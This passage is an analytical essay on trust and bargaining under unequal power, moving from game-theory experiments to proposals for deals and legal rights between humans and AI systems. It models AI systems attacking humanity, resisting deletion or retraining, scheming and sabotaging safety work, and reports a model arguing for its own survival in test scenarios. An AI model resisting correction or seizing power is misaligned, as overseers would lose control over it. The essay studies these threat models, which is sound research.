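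An extortioner can demand only so much, because a partner who gains almost nothing by cooperating has almost no reason to cooperate. Two extortioners who meet are left with 1 each. A partner who thinks the extortioner might change can hold out for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

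People do hold out against extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, designed to encourage cooperation but not to come out ahead. Students cooperated 34.2 per cent of the time with extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent of the time with generous ones, although cooperating paid about equally well in both cases. Extortionate programs earned more than every kind of partner they met, but generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than extortionate ones. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less with the harshest extortionate program lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

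People give in more readily when they know that resistance is useless. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs did better than generous ones when the game was long and participants knew they were playing a computer. Whether participants know this may matter in experiments with AI players. The weaker side can also benefit from stubbornness. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner gets its highest payoff by offering an equal split. Each side would therefore like the other to see it as unable to change.

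Having more power can make a party more likely to exploit its partners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player in each group played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners. In some groups, that central player could also replace a partner every ten rounds with someone who was sitting out and earning nothing. Central players counted as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners while still making it worthwhile for partners to cooperate. Of the central players who couldn't replace partners, 1 of 17 was an extortioner, compared with 13 of the 29 who could.

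| Central players who could replace partners | They earned per round with each partner | Their partners earned |
|---|---|---|
| 13 extortioners | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| 16 others | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

Only a few partners resisted an extortioner, and most of them soon lost their places. Emerson's theory would predict this, since a partner who can be replaced lacks the leverage that the students in the earlier experiment used against the programs. But 16 of the 29 central players had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

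Some circumstances make extortion even more tempting. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* examined a repeated game in which the second player chose how often to cooperate and could earn more than mutual cooperation would pay. Second players who cooperated fairly often, but not always, got more cooperation in return when the first player could see the odds they had chosen than when the first player could see only their actions. Honestly announcing that you will cooperate only some of the time can therefore work better than leaving the other side to guess. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that partners find it harder to discipline an extortioner who earns a bonus for finishing ahead. A stronger party that cares about its lead as well as its income therefore has less to fear from a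 partner's refusal to cooperate.

### Taking the first risk

So far both players have known each other's payoffs, but a weaker party is often unsure what the stronger one wants. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied how two states might overcome such doubts. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, so two trustworthy states are in a stag hunt. An untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. Kydd defined trust as the belief that the other side is trustworthy, expressed as a probability. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with these payoffs:

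| | Both cooperate | Only the other side cooperates | Both defect | Only this side cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy party | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy party | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose a trustworthy party believes the other is trustworthy with probability t, and expects a trustworthy partner to cooperate and an untrustworthy one to defect. It gets 2t − (1 − t) on average by cooperating and t by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if t is at least one half. More generally, the minimum t is L/(L + G), where L is the loss from cooperating with an untrustworthy partner instead of defecting, and G is the gain from returning a trustworthy partner's cooperation instead of exploiting it.

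Unequal parties can need very different amounts of trust. If each would gain 1 from cooperation (G = 1), a weaker party that would lose 9 to a cheat needs to be 90 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate, while a stronger party that would lose only 0.25 needs to be 20 per cent sure. The stronger party can therefore go first more easily.

Going first builds trust only if an untrustworthy party would not have done the same. Suppose each side thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy, which is too little for cooperation with the payoffs in the table. They could start with a smaller round of the same game, and cooperate in the main round only if both cooperated in the small one. The table below gives each type's average total over both rounds, assuming that trustworthy parties cooperate in the small round, untrustworthy ones defect, and each side believes what it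 sees:

| Size of the small round, relative to the main one | Trustworthy party cooperates first | Trustworthy party defects first | Untrustworthy party cooperates first | Untrustworthy party defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

If the small round is only a fifth as big as the main one, an untrustworthy party will also cooperate in it so that it can cheat for more later, and cooperation is therefore no evidence of trustworthiness. If the two rounds are the same size, even a trustworthy party won't take the risk. If the small round is half the size of the main one, only a trustworthy party cooperates, so one round of cooperation raises trust from 20 per cent to certainty. Any size between 0.4 and 0.67 times that of the main round would work.

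Kydd concluded that some suitable size always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at first. In this version of the model, the size must lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). This range is narrow when trust is low. When trust is 10 per cent, it runs from 0.2 to 0.25, and two governments with no common measure of the stakes could easily miss it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money in random pairs. The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd expected. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the first round was smallest, and nearly 85 per cent when it was largest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round was medium-sized. But they cooperated much less than the model predicts, and their initial level of trust made a big difference.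 When players knew that only a third of the others were trustworthy, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the main round even after a medium-sized first round. Some players behaved much as theorists who think states must always assume the worst about each other would expect, although always assuming the worst is not rational in this game.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd used the model to explain the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from eastern Europe. A leader who still hoped to expand westwards would have wanted to keep those forces. Kydd thought that steps like this eventually persuaded even very suspicious Americans that the Soviet Union no longer hoped to expand. But each side could still have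 destroyed the other, so neither had to risk its survival by trusting the other.

A party that is about to become far stronger has more difficulty reassuring others. Suppose that a small state gives its large neighbour a 20 per cent chance of being trustworthy, and that the neighbour will soon be able to seize something worth 100 times anything now in dispute. The neighbour's first concession must then be worth at least 40 per cent of that later prize to be evidence of trustworthiness, and nothing it could concede today is worth that much. An untrustworthy neighbour can return every disputed village and keep every treaty for years, because it gives up little compared with what it expects to take. A trustworthy neighbour would have to give up part of its future power to be believed, for instance by dismantling the forces that would make the seizure possible.

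### What people do when they are exposed

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game, the best-known measure of trust between strangers, in 1995. A sender receives $10 and can pass any part of it to an anonymous receiver. The experimenters triple whatever the sender passes on, and the receiver then decides how much to return. The two play once, so a purely selfish receiver would return nothing, and a sender who expected this would send nothing. In the first version, 30 of 32 senders sent something. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66.

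Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin combined the results of 162 versions of the game in 2011, covering more than 23,000 participants in 35 countries. Senders passed on about half of their money, and receivers returned about 37 per cent of the amount available to return. Under the usual rules, someone who sends $5 can expect about $5.55 back, so trusting a stranger roughly breaks even.

The receivers returned a good part of the money even though the senders had no power to make them. Hardin's encapsulated interest can't explain this, because the two would never deal with each other again. Baier's goodwill or a habit of fairness fits better. But the sums were small and the receivers knew that researchers would see the results, so we shouldn't assume that a government that could gain a province would show the same restraint.

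Senders also give too little weight to what receivers stand to gain. Evans and Krueger varied how much a sender could lose and how strongly the payoffs tempted the receiver to keep everything. Senders focused on their own possible gains and losses, and often decided without looking up the receiver's payoffs. This mistake is serious for someone dealing with a much stronger party, because that party's temptation is the main thing to find out about.

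*Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2015) varied how far participants depended on a partner, and found that dependent participants trusted their partners more than powerful ones did. The dependent participants would have been wary if they had reasoned like the players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since a partner who can easily do without them has little reason to treat them well. *How Power Affects Our Faith in Others* (Reimann and Schilke, 2015), an article about the experiments, reports that participants with little power entrusted more money to their partners.

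Schilke and colleagues attribute this to hope. People who need a partner to be kind want to believe that the partner is kind, which makes them more willing to trust. Cook and the other researchers, quoted by Stanford News (2015), suggested that such trust benefits societies because hierarchies might otherwise lose much of their stability and coordination. People at the bottom of a hierarchy may not share in those benefits.

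The finding also bears on who will take the first risk. The stronger party can usually do so more safely, since it would lose less if it were wrong, but it may not want to if power makes people less trusting. The weaker party may take the risk instead, although it has far more to lose. It then trusts because it badly needs the stronger party to be kind, so its trust is very little evidence of whether the stronger party is.

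Trust of this kind would probably fail Baier's test, because people who realised that their confidence came from their dependence would have reason to doubt it. They can check for this by asking whether they would think as well of their partner if they had somebody else to turn to.

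## Could humans and AI systems strike bargains that both would keep?

An AI system today depends on its developer more than a worker depends on an employer. The developer owns it, controls most of what it sees, and can retrain or delete it. If AI systems become much more capable, humans could become the weaker party. A bargain between the two would have to survive that shift in power, and such shifts make bargains between states hard to keep.

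Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think humans would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue. Corporations, which also pursue their own goals, already have these rights. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. Salib and Goldstein assume that these systems are at least partly misaligned, so some of their goals conflict with what humans want. The proposal covers only moderately powerful systems, which humans can't reliably control but which couldn't defeat humanity without significant losses.

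### Attack or ignore

The law currently treats an AI system as property. If a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals, the owner gains by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the authorities would help the owner if the old system resisted. The old system can't achieve what it wants if its owner deletes it or changes its goals, so it has a reason to resist and to disable anyone who might help the owner.

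Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game between two players, humans and AI. To attack is to try to disempower the other side for good. For humans, that includes shutting a system down or retraining it. To ignore is to let the other side pursue its goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI ignores | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

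This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and end up with 1,000, when they could have had 3,000. Only the order of the payoffs matters. That order reflects four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the resources its victim would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, striking is better than waiting for the other side to strike, and a war in which both attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, such as a stag hunt. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

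Threatening to punish AI systems that break the law would not help, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

### Protection from deletion

Humans could instead promise not to delete a system or change its goals against its will. The owner could still make it work for human purposes nearly all the time. In this version of the game, humans choose whether to exploit the system or ignore it, and the AI chooses whether to attack or obey:

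| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500; 3,500 | 3,000; 3,000 |

The only equilibrium is for humans to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying and would get 1,000 by attacking, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and would get 3,000 by leaving it alone. Both are better off than in a war. But humans are safe only as long as they keep exploiting the AI, because if they left it alone, it would get 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000.

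The arrangement is also fragile. It works by moving 1,500 of the humans' original 5,000 to the AI. The AI must end up with more than 1,000 or it will attack, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting it. Both conditions can hold only if attacking a passive opponent was worth more than 4,000 before the transfer. Salib and Goldstein show that if it was worth 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can keep the peace. If the AI gets 1,001, humans keep 2,998 and would rather leave it alone, which gives the AI a reason to attack.

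An AI would also have trouble believing the promise. Everything the protection gives the AI is something humans could have had, so humans would gain by withdrawing it later. An AI that expects this faces the first game again. And if humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they have the usual motive for a preventive war.

### Trade under contract

Contracts avoid part of this problem because they create gains for both sides. Suppose a buyer and a seller can each gain from a sale, but either could cheat by taking the other's goods or money and giving nothing in return. A court that makes cheats pay damages changes the payoffs:

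| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their word | 3 each | 3 each |
| One cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Without the court, this is the familiar prisoner's dilemma, and no sale takes place. With it, each side does best by keeping its word.

Humans and AI could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the case and nobody to bring it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If the two sides make one such deal in every round, each gains 3 a round for as long as they stay at peace. A successful attack gains 5,000, but either side can attack only once. After 1,667 rounds of deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained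 from the attack.

The right to make contracts is worth little to an AI without the rights to own property and to sue for damage. If an AI couldn't own property, anyone could take its earnings. If it couldn't sue people who damaged it, they could get what they wanted by threatening to damage it. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could extort their wealth.

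They would withhold some rights that people have. An AI with a right to improve itself could suddenly become much stronger, which would upset the bargain. An AI with a right to reproduce could copy itself until AI systems far outnumbered people. Privacy would let an AI develop new abilities in secret and make its strength harder to judge. They have no firm view on voting, since foreign companies and resident non-citizens often have secure contracts without a vote. But foreign companies can usually take their business elsewhere if a government treats them badly, while an AI whose owner controls its hardware may not be able to.

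Salib and Goldstein cite the research on India's medieval ports, Israeli voters and trade between states as evidence that trade prevents violence. But Muslim merchants in the Indian ports were safe partly because their neighbours could neither seize nor copy the network that made them useful, whereas a developer can copy an AI system as often as it likes and retrain a copy that refuses to work. Until AI systems can resist this, they have little leverage, so humans would have to grant them rights before being forced to.

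### How much future trade is enough?

The figure of 1,667 rounds leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only of extremely patient players. With a discount factor of δ, gaining 3 a round for ever is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, it is worth 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough to reach 5,000.

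This condition is harder to meet when rounds are longer. If the two sides trade every day, a daily discount factor of 0.9994 is equivalent to about 0.80 a year, which many people and companies would meet. If they trade once a year, even a player who valued next year as much as this one would need the chance of trade ending in any year to be below 0.06 per cent, and nobody could be that sure about relations between humans and fast-changing AI systems.

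The size of each deal matters just as much. Trade is better than a successful attack if the gain from each round is more than (1 − δ) times the prize, where δ is the party's discount factor per round. For trade to be better, a party with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 must gain more than 5 per cent of what it could seize each year. An AI system that thinks it has an even chance of being replaced within a year, and cares nothing for what its successor gets, must gain more than half the prize each year. Developers now replace their models often, so the assumption that an AI system will be patient is one of the weakest points in the argument.

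The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned by trading. A real attacker could probably keep those earnings. Past trade would then not deter an attack, so future trade would have to be worth more than the prize in every round to prevent one.

Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, peace doesn't follow automatically. Salib and Goldstein point out that the game has become a stag hunt. If V is the value of continued trade, the payoffs are:

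| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI trades | 0; 5,000 | V; V |

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Suppose one side thinks the other will trade with probability p. It gets pV on average by trading and 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p) by attacking, so trading is better only if p is more than 1,000/(V − 4,000):

| Value of continued trade | How sure each side must be that the other will trade |
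|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 5,500 | 66.7% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 16.7% |

When trade is worth 5,001 in total, the game is technically no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but the slightest doubt about the other side would still lead to war. Trade becomes the less risky choice only when it is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 rounds without discounting, or a discount factor above 0.9995. Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is both less risky and more rewarding, but the small worked example in their appendix supports only the second claim. In that example, mutual trade earns each side 12, attacking a trader earns 10, mutual attack earns 2, and trading with an attacker earns 0. Against an opponent equally likely to trade or attack, both choices earn 6 on average, so neither is safer.

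Their further argument for legal rights fits the stag hunt better. If the outcome depends on what each side expects, humans can help by showing early that they intend to trade. Granting rights to AI systems that are still weak would be a convincing signal, because humans would be giving up some of what the systems produce when they could have kept it all. Humans can also take this first risk more safely while they are the stronger party.

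### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from Fearon's model of war as failed bargaining. He thinks AGI and humanity are unusually likely to fail to reach deals that both would prefer to fighting. They could fight even if AI systems had no government of their own, since poorly coordinated systems could still disrupt human states as guerrillas do.

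Bargaining is difficult partly because an AI system's strength is hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. There has been no war between humans and AI systems to learn from, and the weapons might be unfamiliar, since a virus that kills people does nothing to software. Researchers have little insight into how a system makes decisions, and it may behave quite differently outside test conditions.

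Uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war if both sides were uncertain in the same way. But humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who are used to obedient software may think they can't lose. The two sides may then find no terms that both prefer to war, as happened with Russia and Japan in 1904. Goldstein recommends better tests of abilities that matter in war, realistic war games, more research into how AI systems work internally, and AI systems that weigh evidence more as humans do.

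Rapid shifts of power are another danger. As developers add data and computing power to make AI systems more capable, the average error falls smoothly, but researchers have found that particular abilities can appear suddenly. If AI systems also take over the work of improving AI, progress could become much faster. The two sides might adjust a bargain to a gradual change, but a sudden jump would leave them little time.

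Carrying out some bargains would itself shift power between the two sides. Humans who let a system improve itself may be unable to enforce the rest of the deal, and a system that accepts a reliable off-switch has far less to bargain with afterwards. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. These limits would address the problem directly, but rival developers and governments would all have to accept them, and each would worry about the others cheating.

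If a war began, the two sides might be unable to limit it. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side will hold back only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the other will too.

Human enemies get that confidence partly from focal points, such as a river, a national border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities. Even tit for tat is hard if neither side can tell which response would match the other's action.

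The remedies here are more speculative. Goldstein suggests separating civilian AI systems from military ones, giving some of them physical bodies, or setting aside a territory for them, perhaps Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that enemies publish price lists for acts of war. A list for this conflict might match each human city with a cluster of computers. But destroying a city would kill its people, while an AI system with copies elsewhere could survive the loss of a cluster. Both sides would also need to accept the list before a crisis.

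### Deals with systems too weak to win

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals much smaller in scope than a settlement between humanity and AI. A schemer here is a misaligned system that behaves strategically and may secretly sabotage its developer's safety work. An early schemer is one with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. It can expect a more capable model to replace it soon, and that model may not share its goals.

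A developer could offer to pay such a system for helping to make later systems safe, for example by revealing that it is misaligned, stopping its sabotage, or reporting security flaws it knows about. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees would use it to further the system's interests, as long as this was legal and didn't endanger humanity. Most of the money would probably stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

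Timing makes a large difference to the price. Suppose control of the future is worth 100 to a system, and it gets nothing if it fails to win it:

| System's chance of taking control | Offer it needs if it is sure humans will pay | Offer it needs if it thinks there is a 20% chance they will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than 1 | More than 5 |
| 10% | More than 10 | More than 50 |
| 50% | More than 50 | No offer is enough |

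In the last case, even an offer of everything would be worth only 20 to the system. Redwood Research notes that a system with modest goals, such as one that cared mainly about its own well-being or about animal welfare, would take less to satisfy.

The last column shows why the main obstacle is human credibility. Developers control nearly everything a model learns about the world and routinely test models in invented situations, so a model that receives an offer has good reason to suspect another test. By default, the model will also forget the negotiation, while the humans keep any information it revealed.

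Lukas Finnveden has proposed that AI companies say publicly when they will be honest with their models. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues for limits on lying to models so that the two sides can negotiate. In May 2026, Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turned the idea into rules that a company could adopt. The company would reserve a pair of markers for statements that a model most needs to be able to trust, and would promise not to put deliberate lies between them. It would also block outsiders from using the markers, log every use and publish quarterly compliance reports.

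The draft makes exceptions for false statements in the text a model first learns from, and for rare safety tests on models that have learned not to rely on the markers. The company would also promise not to make false offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy. It would keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it deploys, so it could later compensate them for harm they suffered by helping.

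Honesty of this kind rules out some experiments that would show how models behave when they think an offer is real. It also can't entirely solve the problem it addresses, because a model has to believe that the company really adopted the policy, and most of its evidence for that comes through the company. Forethought hopes that advanced models will be able to tell years of genuine public discussion from a forgery.

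Another approach is to rely less on trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends giving priority to deals that the parties can complete and verify soon, so that nothing depends on what humans do decades later. African villagers similarly required armed caravans to pay in advance. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, lists tools for examining an AI's internal workings among the things that might make its commitments verifiable, but no such tool exists for examining a company's intentions.

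### What developers have promised

Actual promises to AI systems are more modest than these proposals. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record the model's preferences about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

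Safety was one of the reasons Anthropic gave. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes resorted to harmful ones when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic's other reasons included the possibility, which it called speculative, that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

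In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was fairly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic acted on both requests. Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that paying users could still talk to the model. When interviewers asked what it wanted, Opus 3 said it would like to keep exploring and sharing its ideas, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but don't edit. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

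These promises most resemble the protection from deletion in Salib and Goldstein's second game. They are easier to believe than that protection because storing weights costs the company very little. But they offer little to a model with goals beyond its own existence, since a stored model can't pursue them, and no outsider can enforce the promises on a model's behalf. Their main value for bargaining may be the record they create. Redwood Research argues that humans should build a history of kept promises now, including deals that pay out immediately, so that later systems have some reason to believe larger offers.

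### Would rights make AI more dangerous?

An AI that can earn and own money could spend it on computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it was strong enough. Salib and Goldstein agree that this could happen, but only if a moderately powerful system used its rights to become so strong that it no longer feared humans or gained anything by trading with them. They argue that the same system would attack anyway without rights, so rights at worst postpone the war, although the later war might be harder for humans to win.

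This reply depends on their claim that war is almost certain without rights. Suppose humans would have a 50 per cent chance of losing a war with AI today. Suppose also that granting the AI rights has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the peace, and otherwise leads to a later war that the AI is strong enough to be sure of winning. If war is certain without rights, granting them cuts the risk of defeat from 50 to 40 per cent. If the chance of war without rights is only 60 per cent, granting them raises the risk of defeat from 30 to 40 per cent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of war with or without rights, and the first game can't supply one because it assumes a ranking of payoffs that makes both sides attack.

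Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. An AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. The law could forbid it to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons, and require it to report how it uses computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet done any harm. Humans could also make an attack less attractive, perhaps with an off-switch that worked only some of the time, or a system for crippling the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. These measures could slow a dangerous accumulation of power, but the fines would work only while the courts were strong enough to collect them.

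Another objection is that neither humans nor AI systems act as a single player. A company that breaks its contract with an AI keeps the profit, while everyone shares the danger of retaliation. Suppose the company gains 10 by cheating but destroys trust worth 1,000 to humanity, including 5 to the company itself. The company still comes out 5 ahead, so it will cheat even though humanity loses 1,000.

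Salib and Goldstein see law as the solution, because it gives companies, judges and police officers a common rule to follow. Even a judge who understood the game perfectly would be unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if the AI were legally property. They add that many copies of one AI might act as a single player if they had the same goals and could coordinate. Their answer is reasonable within one country but less convincing between countries, since an AI with secure rights in one might still see another deleting systems like it.

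Goldstein suggests building AI systems in many different ways, so that they would find it hard to unite against humans. But those differences may also leave them unable to make a peace agreement that binds them all.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has called protecting the welfare of AI models "very dangerous". He argues that telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, December 2026). This worry applies more strongly to legal rights than to keeping weights in storage. Developers correct a faulty system mainly by retraining it or shutting it down, and both count as attacks in Salib and Goldstein's first game.

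They can partly answer this, because their case for rights depends only on how AI systems behave, so nobody would have to decide whether the systems have feelings or tell them that they do. They also expect that if an AI did something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power, the public would quickly agree to override its rights. That should reassure people who fear losing control, but an AI could foresee it too and would have less reason to rely on rights that humans can easily cancel.

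Anthropic tries both to train models to regard retirement more calmly and to make retirement less threatening. This may make models easier to control, since a model with less to fear from shutdown may resist it less. But a model may instead learn from the protection that its survival is worth defending.

The deals that Redwood Research proposes avoid much of this conflict. A developer could still shut down or retrain a system that had accepted payment, and the foundation would continue to hold the money for the purposes the system chose. So the system would have something to gain by cooperating even if it expected to be switched off.

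## What would protect humans from an AI that neither needs nor fears them?

Humans and AI systems will keep their bargains only while each side has something to gain or lose. Salib and Goldstein accept that the legal rights they propose would do little good if human work became worthless to AI. An AI might still trade for metals or land that people own, but only until it had bought them.

### Will human work keep its value?

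People may stay better than AI at some tasks for a while, perhaps because robots are clumsy with delicate objects or because training data for some jobs is scarce. Salib and Goldstein think people will probably lose this lead. Trade would then depend on comparative advantage, which people can have even if the AI is better at everything.

Smith (2024) applied this idea to wages in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power is worth $1,000 when an AI uses it to see a patient for an hour, and $2,000 when it is used for electrical engineering. A human doctor's hour with the patient is worth $200. The AI is five times better as a doctor, but the patient should still see the human, because the computing power is worth more in engineering. Smith argues that this holds even if AI gets cheaper, because a richer society wants more of what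 AI does best, so there is always a more valuable use for it.

The argument works only if something limits AI but not people. Chips could be that limit, because people don't consume them. Time couldn't, because an AI can copy itself, and energy couldn't, because people use it too. For example, an AI might repair a server using an hour on a chip and 1 unit of energy, while a person doing the same repair would need 10 units of energy for food, heating and transport.

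| What is scarce | Price of an hour on a chip | Price of a unit of energy | Cost if the AI does the repair | Cost of supporting the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 | 1 | 101 | 10 |
| Energy | 1 | 100 | 101 | 1,000 |

When chips are scarce, both sides gain from any wage between 10 and 101. But when energy is scarce, the AI would lose by paying people enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein say that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

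Smith thinks chips will probably remain a limit, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But chip factories and data centres also use land and energy, so those could become the limit if chips became easier to make. In a 2026 repost, Smith wrote that the main economic danger is that AI will take too much land and energy, and called for laws to stop data centres from doing so. Smith expects governments to step in before people starve. That seems reasonable while people own the AI and governments can control its owners, but a law gives little protection against an AI that has no reason to fear the government.

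Even if people keep their jobs, they may lose their bargaining power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Computers take over every task essential for growth, and people may keep some of the others. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages would still be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources.

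Suppose workers now earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of income, and after automation they earn 90 of its 10,000. Their income has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to 0.9 per cent. In Restrepo's model, total output after automation is just the sum of what computers and people each produce, so a general strike would reduce it by less than 1 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein mention that human work could stay important for a long time, even when machines make most goods cheap. People then spend a larger share of their income on whatever still needs slow human labour, as they did on services while farming and manufacturing became more efficient. But this would protect only work that machines can't do or that customers want a person to do.

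High wages would not show that this protection would last. In the economists Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, which Smith summarises, people work at a shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do. Their work still complements the machines while only a few such tasks remain, and wages can rise very high. If machines take over the last task, human labour suddenly becomes a poor substitute for them and wages collapse, though not to zero.

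### Ants and sunlight

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) answers that this is because we can't communicate with ants, not because they are weak. A million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day. For perhaps $5 they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, and they could also clear pipes and mend cracks that people can't reach. We can't force ants to do this work. We can only kill them and take their crumbs. If we could talk to them, both sides would gain from trade.

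An AI could talk to us, so we could try to bargain with it. Grace points out that even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way, as ants might leave a kitchen in return for a plate of honey. But such an offer saves the stronger party, at most, the effort and resources needed to remove the weaker one. Grace also concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans can eventually, and we will then be less useful to it than ants could be to us.

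Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, replied to the trade argument in 2024 that an AI might get what people sell more cheaply elsewhere, or value the resources that keep them alive more than their work. The same limits applied to the cooks who traded meals for machine parts.

Some optimists argue instead that space is so large that an AI could easily spare the Earth. The Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that used all the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving us our share. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77. That is the same fraction of his fortune, but he has no reason to hand it over. So an AI would not have to care about us very much to spare us, but it would have to care a little.

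### Thompson's four cases

Thompson argues that even an AI that doesn't care about people might have reasons not to take everything they have. In his model, a superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. He considers four cases, and in each new one he removes one of the humans' protections.

In the first case, governments can still punish the AI. If it steals, humans can recover the zinc and cut off its electricity or computing power, so it would rather trade. The threat is believable only if humans would lose less by punishing the AI than they lost from the theft. Suppose they lose 20 from a theft. If they would lose only 5 by punishing it, they will do so, and the AI trades, but if they would lose 30, they will let the theft go, and the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

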